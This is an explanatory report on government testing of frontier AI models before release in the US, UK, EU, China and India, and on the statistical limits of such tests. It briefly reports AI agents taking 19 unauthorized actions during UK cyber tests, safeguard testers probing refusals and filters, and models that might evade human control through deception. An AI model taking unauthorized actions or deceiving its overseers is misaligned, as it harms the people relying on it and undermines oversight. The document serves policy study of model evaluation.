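# Government review of AI models before release, and the risks of cyber and biological misuse

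## What is a pre-release government review of an AI model?

A pre-release government review is a test of an AI model that a government agency, or someone working for one, carries out before the developer makes the model generally available. In the United States, a testing centre in the Commerce Department runs these reviews, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence agency, has also done so since the summer of 2026. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, runs them. The testers measure the model and tell the developer what they found. Developers take part voluntarily. Neither country has a law requiring a model to pass a government test before people can use it, so the comparison with drug approval, where a regulator can keep a drug off the market, is mostly misleading.

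### Models, weights and safeguards

The reviews concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is ordinary now. Only a few companies build frontier models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a government can cover much of the field with a handful of agreements.

A model's weights are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that a developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. They are the product of that training, which is expensive. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a model as, at its core, a set of weights, and a system as a particular setup for using the model. Chatbots are systems, and so are agents, which are models with tools and permission to act by themselves.

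Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Someone who uses the model through the developer's servers can only send it requests, and the developer can monitor or limit those requests, or cut off the person's access. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can take back the release of such an open-weight model, even if a warning comes later.

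Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to prevent harmful use. The developer builds some of them into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model, such as filters that scan inputs and outputs, checks on who holds an account, and monitoring for suspicious patterns. An engineer can quickly switch off a filter, but removing trained refusals generally means altering the weights or training a separate version.

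Testers run two kinds of test, which people often confuse. A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries and nothing stops it. In a safeguard test, testers act as attackers to find out how hard it is to get past the refusals, filters and account checks. A refusal is a good result in a safeguard test but nearly useless in a capability test, because a model that declines to write an attack program may still be able to write one.

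*UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (eWeek, 2026) reports that UK AISI ran 122 cyber tests in late July 2026 on agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute gave the agents internet access and switched off the companies' cyber filters to measure the models' full capabilities. It recorded 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of the runs. These results are weak evidence of how often a paying customer's agent would do the same with the filters on. eWeek also asked whether the government should test the bare model or the agent with its tools, passwords and network access, which any testing law would have to settle.

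### From agreement to release

A review starts when the government and the developer sign an access agreement, often a memorandum of understanding, which sets the terms on which testers see the model. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the first American memoranda as not legally binding, which means officials could not take a company to court for withdrawing from one.

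The developer then supplies the model, often in a different version from the one the public will get. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the American testing centre, said in its May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. Refusals get in the way of measuring a model's ability, so the developer prepares a copy that will attempt the task. In some cases testers may have received only the guarded version, and capability results from those cases deserve less trust. NIST's announcements do not specify whether testers receive the weights themselves or reach the model through the developer's servers.

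Testers may then ask the model questions with known answers, give it long tasks with many steps, or place it in a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which it tries to carry out an attack from start to finish. Much of their effort goes into elicitation, which means giving the model suitable tools, prompts, time and computing power so that it shows its full ability, because careless testing will underestimate that ability.

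Some of this review happens in classified settings. The 2026 agreements support classified testing, and evaluators from across the government can take part. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of AI and national security experts from several agencies. NIST gives no reason for the secrecy, but it is probably that a good test question about a weapon or a method of breaking into a network can itself be a secret.

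Afterwards the testers report to the developer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how its specialists look for ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems so that the companies can fix them. Both companies gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards for this work. The public hears much less. In January 2026, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked which companies had given early access to their newest models. He replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models under test, for commercial and security reasons, and that the institute publishes results where it can (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

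In the last step, the developer alone decides what to do. It can release the model as planned, strengthen the filters, hold the model back, or give it to a few trusted partners, organisations that get access before the public or instead of it. It can also disregard the report. Developers who gave evidence to members of the British Parliament assured them that they would not release unsafe models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the members also found that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. Two companies could therefore act differently on the same worrying report, and both could claim to have kept their promise.

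### The American testing agreements

The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. On 29 August 2024, the institute announced its first agreements, one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after public release. It would work with the companies on ways to evaluate and reduce risks, and it planned to work with its British counterpart to give them feedback on possible safety improvements.

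The agreements continued after President Trump rescinded the policy behind them, Biden's order, on the day he took office in January 2025. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining, as MeriTalk reported, of regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre's testing still came to focus on national security. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had by then renegotiated theirs to fit the new administration's priorities. The 2024 announcement emphasised safety research and trustworthy AI, while the 2026 one concerns national-security capabilities, classified testing and the state of international competition.

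CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. That total may not be limited to pre-release reviews, though press accounts tend to present it that way. NIST gave the figure after a sentence that covers testing before release, assessment after release and "other research", and it provided neither a breakdown nor a list of models. The figure therefore doesn't show how many models the government saw before the public did.

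Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted all five major American frontier developers as participants after the May announcement, though that count leaves out Meta, which also builds large general-purpose models. The article also reported that the centre had no permanent legal standing because bills to give it one had not passed. As a result, according to The Next Web, the arrangement has no basis in statute and gives the government no power to block a release.

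On 29 September 2026, according to the Commerce Department, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI was renamed again, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change gave the centre no new powers. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By the time of the renaming, there was also a second, classified process, in which a different agency had the deciding role.

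### Executive Order 14409

Trump created that second process with Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. Much of the order is about defending computer networks, through better protection for federal systems and a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate fixes for software flaws. Section 3 deals with new AI models. Summaries of it are often imprecise, so the account below follows the text printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

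The section gives three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the process. They are the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary acting through the director of the NSA, and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. NIST, the parent of the Commerce Department's testing centre, is named only as one of the bodies they must consult.

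Paragraph (a) tells them to build a classified benchmark that measures how good AI models are at advanced cyber tasks, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order gives no other public definition of a covered frontier model, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given model is one.

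Paragraph (b) provides for a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. It can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early, with the stated purpose of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order says CISA should help arrange access to such tools for infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

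Under paragraph (c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models.

The 30 days in paragraph (b) count back from the planned release to "other trusted partners", not from public release. Summaries often omit this. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) summarised the order as asking companies to share previews with the government before they release models to the public, which is true but leaves out the partner stage. If a developer gives the government access on 1 September and opens the model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 October, the 30 days are over, but the public may still be waiting in November, and the developer may never release the model generally. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the government can have access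 much more than a month before the public does.

It can also be much shorter, because "up to 30 days" is a maximum and three days of access would fit the wording. The word "other" suggests that the drafters counted the government as the first trusted partner. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the clause in a similar way, as an exclusive preview for the US government. It is less clear what happens when a developer plans no partner stage, because the clause then has no date to count back from. The detailed framework may settle this, but officials finished it in August and had not published it by mid-October.

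The order's threshold concerns only cyber capability, so the order is not a safeguard against AI-assisted bioweapons. The words "biological" and "chemical" do not appear in it. A model that could talk a novice through growing a dangerous virus but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not become a covered frontier model, and the 30-day provision would not apply to it. CAISI could still test the model, since biosecurity is within its remit, but only under its own voluntary agreement with the developer.

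The design has drawn other criticism. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, which leaves nobody outside in a position to catch a mistake. It also objects that no published criteria govern who may be a trusted partner. This second objection seems easier to address, because the government could publish criteria for partners without revealing anything about the benchmark.

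Participation is hard to judge from outside. By late August 2026, the NSA had taken a key role in the voluntary programme, but its deputy director did not say which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

The disclaimer in paragraph (c) limits what officials may do under section 3 but doesn't change their powers under other laws, and in 2026 the government restricted named models by other means. How much the disclaimer should reassure developers is therefore debatable. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". That is wrong as a description of the order's text, but the claim is about how officials behave, so only their conduct can support it.

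### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Safety Institute reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before deployment, half a year before the first American agreements. It was renamed the AI Security Institute a year later. Its access also depends on the companies' goodwill. Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that the institute receives recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. Microsoft announced in May that it would submit models to both the British and the American testers, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

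In another ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, the government says the institute has tested over 30 models and that its findings led to "tangible changes" before deployment. Without a published list of those changes, readers have to take that claim largely on trust.

The Commons committee that heard the developers' assurances counted the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards. It wants a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, with powers to demand independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training, and delay or prohibit deployment. No British or American testing body currently has the power to stop a release. Narayan has declined to rule out legislation, but as of August 2026 the government had not committed to any.

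The European Union, by contrast, has made cooperation compulsory. Its AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, a broader class than frontier models. The duties began to apply in 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Commission, through its AI Office, can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require the provider to correct problems or reduce risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

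These powers apply to companies wherever they have their headquarters, but a provider does not have to submit each new model and wait for the Commission's approval. The Next Web has written that the Commission can demand to evaluate models before they reach the European market, and can restrict access to that market. Even on that reading, a model goes on sale unless the Commission decides to intervene. How often the AI Office will intervene depends partly on its staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that judged the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

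## Which dangers do officials give as the reason for early review?

Governments repeatedly cite four dangers when they explain why they want to review AI models early: cyberattacks carried out with AI, help with making biological weapons, misinformation, and deepfakes, which are fabricated images, recordings or videos of real people. They don't treat the four alike. Besides testing models for a danger, a government can order labels on AI-made content, put duties on online platforms, prosecute offenders, or control the materials an attacker would need. Officials often name a danger in the opening lines of a document and then leave it out of the passages on testing, so the dangers they mention don't reliably show which ones they want to test for.

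Misinformation is any false content, while disinformation is false content that someone spreads on purpose. Officials use the two terms rather loosely.

### The Bletchley summit and the Biden order

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, endorsed a joint statement there. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) sorts the risks into two groups. The first is a broad list that includes human rights, fairness, privacy and bias. It also includes "unforeseen risks" from the ability to manipulate content or generate deceptive content, which would include deepfakes, though the declaration doesn't use that word.

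The second group concerned frontier models. The signatories were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier models might worsen other risks, such as disinformation. Cybersecurity and biotechnology are fields in which a more capable model might do something new and dangerous, while disinformation is an old problem that AI might make bigger. A UK Government press release on the summit listed all three side by side without this distinction, which is how people usually remember the declaration.

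The signatories placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety testing on developers. They promised only to build up public-sector expertise and testing tools, not to have governments test models before release. They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring harmful capabilities, to prevent misuse, loss of control and "the amplification of other risks". On a fair reading, disinformation was still among the things the signatories wanted developers to measure.

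President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), two days before the summit opened. The order is far more specific about who must test for what. Its opening section lists disinformation, fraud, discrimination and bias among the harms of irresponsible AI, but its legally binding part is narrower.

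That part applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The drafters gave three examples. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyber operations by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. Or it might evade human control through deception. None of the examples involved false content. A model met the definition even if its developer had fitted safeguards, so a company couldn't escape the duty by training its model to refuse.

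Companies building such models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights from theft, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until NIST had written guidance on those tests, the order required results on four subjects:

- lowering the barrier to biological weapons for groups other than states
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them
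- using software or tools "to influence real or virtual events"
- self-replication or propagation

Someone determined to find disinformation in this list could point to the third item. The more natural reading is that it concerns agents.

Until the Commerce Department set a better test, whether the order covered a model also depended on how much computing power was used to train it. The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models, but 10^23, a thousandth as much, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genetic code. The order contains no explanation for the difference, but its drafters presumably thought that a specialised biology model could be dangerous even if it was fairly small.

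Under Biden's order, companies ran the tests and reported the results, but officials could not veto a release, so this was not a government review. The order did determine which results the government would demand, and its legal basis probably influenced that choice. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. An automated hacking tool is much easier to link to national defence than a misleading article is. Requiring companies to test for false content would also have invited a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects a good deal of false speech.

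In his executive order, Biden told the Energy Department to develop tools for evaluating whether models could generate biological, chemical and nuclear threats. As a second barrier against biological weapons, he asked for a framework to encourage companies that sell made-to-order genetic material to screen their orders and customers. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require the scientists they funded to buy from suppliers who followed the framework. Screening can stop an attacker who has already got good advice from a model, because the attacker still needs the material.

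Biden's order asked the Commerce Department to report on ways to authenticate synthetic content (material made or altered by algorithms), label it with hidden watermarks and detect it. Federal agencies would get guidance on labelling their own official material so that the public could trust it. "Testing" in this section of the order refers to testing the labelling and detection software. The section also requested a study of how to stop models from producing child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people without their consent, which was the closest it came to a demand on the models themselves.

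### China and India put content first

When China signed the Bletchley Declaration, it already regulated public AI services out of a different concern, the content they produce. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of the state, promotes terrorism or spreads false and harmful information. A provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, these requirements have covered most chatbots open to the Chinese public, and companies have treated the filing as a condition of launch.

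A technical standard that a Chinese government committee published in early 2024 describes the assessment. A provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The first group of risks concerns violations of core socialist values, and others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of people's rights. At least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should decline, and the model must decline at least 95 percent of them. The standard adds a set of harmless questions, of which the model may refuse no more than 5 percent, so that providers cannot pass by making a model refuse everything.

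The Chinese review is almost purely a test of safeguards, so the assessors learn little about what the model could do for a hacker or a bioweapon-maker who got around the refusals. As the Chinese system shows, a state can test for content before release if it is willing to list in advance what a model may not say. The common explanation that Western governments leave false content out of their tests because nobody can test for it therefore seems too simple. Few democratic governments would want to write such a list, and an American government would have serious trouble defending it in court.

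India came close to a permission system in March 2024, after a run of political worries about content. On 26 December 2023 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory about misinformation spread through deepfakes, according to IAPP's *India's Foray Into Regulating AI*. Google's chatbot, Gemini, then gave a journalist an answer about the prime minister. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) connects the ministry's next step to that answer and to the approaching national elections.

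On 1 March the ministry told online platforms to seek its "explicit permission" before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, called this a "rushed foray" into regulation. The ministry also told platforms to ensure that their systems showed no bias or discrimination and didn't threaten the integrity of elections. They had to put labels or identifying metadata on synthetic media, and the ministry suggested a pop-up to warn users that the model might be wrong.

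Developers therefore needed permission for unreliable models. A model that invented facts about a candidate would have needed the ministry's approval, while a reliable model that could hack into power stations might not have, if its developer could show that it was thoroughly tested. This is close to the reverse of the American approach, under which officials care most about highly capable models.

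Startup founders objected, including Aravind Srinivas of the AI company Perplexity, who called the advisory a "bad move by India". On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement (IPRMENTLAW, 2024). Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, took the quick withdrawal as evidence of the government's agility. A less generous reading is that the ministry had demanded something it wasn't ready to administer. The episode is weak evidence of how well a permission system for content would work, because advisories aren't binding rules under Indian law and this one lasted only two weeks.

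### How the official case narrowed in 2025

By early 2025, Biden's order had been revoked and the British government was revising the purpose of its own testing body. On 14 February, Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says that the institute would study how AI could be used to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and that it would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

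How much changed is debatable. Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. Other parts of his department would deal with bias, through a funding competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told reporters that a more pared-back approach could leave "a whole range of harms" unaddressed, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. His worry has some force because neither of the alternatives Kyle named, at least as he described them, would let officials examine models before public release.

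Neither British document contains the words misinformation or deepfake. This omission and the remark about freedom of speech suggest that false political content was outside the institute's main work. Some fabricated content was within its remit, however. The institute was to set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and one of the team's subjects would be the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The government was also making it illegal to own AI tools built for that purpose. The institute's remit therefore included these images mainly because they were criminal, rather than because they were fake.

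Kyle also mentioned a danger outside the four. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The Bletchley Declaration and Biden's order had also included loss of control. It has remained part of the official case for testing, though ministers tend to say less about it than about hackers and terrorists.

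In July 2025, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio (2025) set out the new US administration's position in *America's AI Action Plan*. They argued mostly for less regulation and complained that Biden's order had foreshadowed "an onerous regulatory regime", but they kept government testing. The section on frontier models, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, recommends that CAISI work with developers to evaluate the most powerful systems for the risks of cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

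The plan's reason for testing was also partly new. The plan said that because American companies lead, the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. By this argument, a test is useful even when it changes nothing about the release. Officials who learn what an American model can do to a hospital network have some warning of what a rival state's model may do later, and they can start on the defences. That purpose is more about intelligence than consumer safety, which helps explain why an administration so hostile to AI regulation didn't close the testing centre.

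The plan proposes several tools at once for handling biological risk, as Biden did, but goes further than he did on genetic material. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the government would enforce this instead of accepting a supplier's or buyer's word. Suppliers would also get a way to share data about suspicious customers. The plan's section on biological risk lists model evaluations last, after the screening measures.

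By contrast, Kratsios and his co-authors recommended in the plan that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity policies and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. This was only a recommendation, although people often say that the plan itself removed misinformation from the framework. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points out that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation or disinformation. Kratsios and his co-authors may have been thinking of NIST's 2024 companion guide for generative AI, which came out of Biden's order and discusses both, but their footnote cites the original framework.

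In the same list of recommendations, they still asked CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of how closely the models follow Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship. A government agency would be testing political content, but the target would be a foreign state's propaganda, and the agency would publish its findings without asking anyone's permission.

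The plan warned that deepfakes used as evidence in court could deny justice to plaintiffs and defendants. It recommended a forensic benchmark for detecting fakes and new guidance on evidence. It also pointed to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump had already signed and which targets sexually explicit deepfakes made without consent. All of these measures apply after someone has made a deepfake.

The European Union took a different approach that same month. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers assess these risks themselves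 and report on their assessment to the AI Office when they bring a model to market.

The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, when it is aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Under this definition, evaluators can test a model's influence on opinion without judging which statements are true. They can measure whether it changes people's minds more effectively than a human does, and whether it can do so by deceiving them. These tests cover only part of the problem, because a crude fake can spread widely without being especially persuasive. The AI Act deals with deepfakes separately, by requiring disclosure that they are artificial. Still, the code shows that officials can include both weapons and influence in model testing.

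### Mythos and the alarm of 2026

American officials had named cyberattacks as a reason for testing well before the spring of 2026, but the issue became more urgent that spring. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws, which malicious hackers could use against critical networks. The company held back a general release and first gave controlled access to defenders through a collaboration called Project Glasswing. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that officials grew more concerned after the company's warning.

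Some of Trump's allies thought Anthropic had brought this on itself. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said on a podcast in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks complained that Amodei had "spiked the cortisol level" and worried everyone, but then conceded there was "some truth to it", because the model did have advanced cyber capabilities.

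This charge is awkward for Sacks to make, because he and two others wrote the Action Plan. Nine months before Amodei's visit, the Action Plan warned that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new risks of cyberattack and recommended that the government test for them. Anthropic certainly influenced the timing and the mood, and a company does benefit when officials believe its product is uniquely powerful. But the record doesn't support the stronger claim that Anthropic invented the concern.

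In June, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, reportedly made the most dramatic claim about Mythos, that it had broken into "almost all" classified systems within hours. Security experts doubted the claim, and it is not good evidence of what the model can do. Classified networks differ a great deal, and many have no connection to the internet. "Broke into" might describe an authorised exercise in which testers had already put the model inside a network, a search for flaws in copies of the software, or an attack from outside on working defences. Outsiders can't tell which of these very different achievements, if any, the claim is based on.

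A separate dispute, sometimes confused with this one, concerns the Commerce Department's restrictions on Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as a safer version of Mythos. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, said in June that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the restrictions. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risks that other publicly available models didn't also present. His argument is about whether one model added to the danger, so it doesn't settle whether AI-enabled hacking is dangerous or rebut Warner.

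The administration's formal language was calmer. Trump said in the opening of Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, that advanced AI makes the nation stronger but also introduces "new national security considerations". The order's review uses a threshold for cyber capability alone. Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The Congressional Research Service compares the order's treatment of advanced models to the way governments already treat sensors, lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military uses. It also sees the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, meaning building human values into models, to AI security.

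Some people who share the underlying worry about misuse criticise the focus on cyber risk. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argued that Mythos had galvanised the national security community around one kind of misuse, and that measures designed for hacking will not fit the next kind, which she expected to be biological. She wrote that the path from a capability to its misuse is clear in cybersecurity, where attacks happen all the time and established channels exist for sharing information about them. Biological attacks are rare, the relevant intelligence is highly sensitive, and government and industry have no established way to exchange it.

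Hersman's comparison may also explain why officials acted on cyber risk first. Anthropic could point to real software flaws, which other people could check and repair. Nobody can responsibly give the same kind of demonstration for a pathogen. Officials should hope never to see evidence as vivid as Mythos in biology, so they shouldn't wait for it before building a comparable review process. This argument is about how governments should prepare, and it doesn't establish how close today's models are to giving serious help with a biological weapon.

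### What each text assigns to testing

The table compares the main texts. "Testing" includes testing by developers or governments. Where the table shows no response to a danger in a text, the country may still have had another law on that danger.

| Text | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Misinformation | Deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese measures (2023) and test standard (2024) | No separate test category | No separate test category | Content testing and filing | Labels |
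| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | Developers report test results | Developers report test results; screening of genetic-material orders | Named in the opening section; no testing duty | Labels, detection and authentication |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Testing by developers | Testing by developers | Named as a risk that AI may amplify; developers encouraged to measure it | "Deceptive content" noted among wider risks |
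| Indian advisory (1 March 2024) | Not addressed | Not addressed | Permission for unreliable models, dropped after two weeks | Labels and metadata |
| UK institute's remit (February 2025) | Government testing and research | Government testing and research | Not listed | Covered only where criminal, such as child abuse images |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Testing by developers | Testing by developers | Testing by developers for "harmful manipulation" | Left to the AI Act's disclosure duty |
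| US AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Government testing | Government testing; screening of genetic-material orders | Proposed removal from NIST's framework | Criminal law, forensics and rules of evidence |
| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Classified government testing; prosecutions | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |

American and British officials came to treat cyberattacks and weapons as reasons to examine the models themselves, but mostly left false content to labelling, rules for online platforms and criminal law. The European and Chinese texts show that this was a choice, and American and British officials had political and legal reasons for it that are unrelated to how well the tests work.

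## What can a test before release show, and what can it miss?

A government can have good reasons to test a model for a danger and still learn little from the test. A result gives useful warning of misuse only under five conditions:

- Testers can measure the harmful ability.
- The ability comes from this model, and people can't already get it from other tools.
- The score has a bearing on real harm.
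- The result still holds after release.
- Someone can act on it in time.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Even if a test measures a model's skill perfectly, the result is no reason to hold the model back if anyone can get the same help from a search engine. And if an alarming result arrives a month after release, officials can do little except warn people.

Measurement is harder than it looks, because models behave partly at random and getting a model's best performance takes skill and money. It looks like the easiest of the five because testers can ask the model to carry out an attack and watch what happens.

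### How many attempts are enough?

A language model picks its words partly by chance, so it may fail a task and then complete it on the next try with identical instructions. Testers therefore repeat each task. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, bases most of its results on 10 attempts by each model at each task.

Ten test runs can easily miss an attack that a model completes only 1% of the time. The chance that all 10 fail is 0.99 to the power of 10, or about 90%, so testers would see a success only about 10% of the time. An attacker who can make 500 attempts has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

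If testers see no success in 10 runs, they can also calculate how high the true success rate could plausibly be. At a true rate of 26%, 10 failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time, so 26% is the one-sided 95% upper bound. A model that fails all 10 runs could therefore still have a true success rate of about one in four.

| Test runs | Chance of seeing a 1% ability at least once | Upper bound on the true rate after no successes |
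|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 6% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 299 | 95% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 0.6% |

These figures assume that each attempt has the same chance of success and that none affects the next, which is often untrue of real attempts. If a model gets stuck at the same step every time, 500 attempts may be little more likely to succeed than one. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts, unless the target's defenders notice the failures too. The figures give a sense of scale but don't forecast any real attack.

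Government testers work with samples this small. When CAISI (2026) and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it got all the way through a simulated corporate network in one of 10 attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%. If the testers had stopped after five attempts, they would have had a 50% chance of missing that success.

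Finding time for repeated runs is harder than paying for them. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, a long run on a cyber task cost the institute about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, 299 runs of one task would cost about $3,000, and 299 runs of each of a hundred tasks would cost about $300,000. A government can afford that, but a review may last only days, which leaves little time for about 30,000 long runs.

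Rare behaviour also matters for safeguards. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models, all trained to refuse harmful requests, on 313 such requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. A model that looked safer than another after a few samples could look worse after a thousand. These models are far weaker than frontier models, and the researchers tested them without the filters that a large developer would add, so the percentages don't carry over to frontier models. But rare failures still add up when a model is heavily used. A model that receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance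 of a harmful answer, will give one a day on average.

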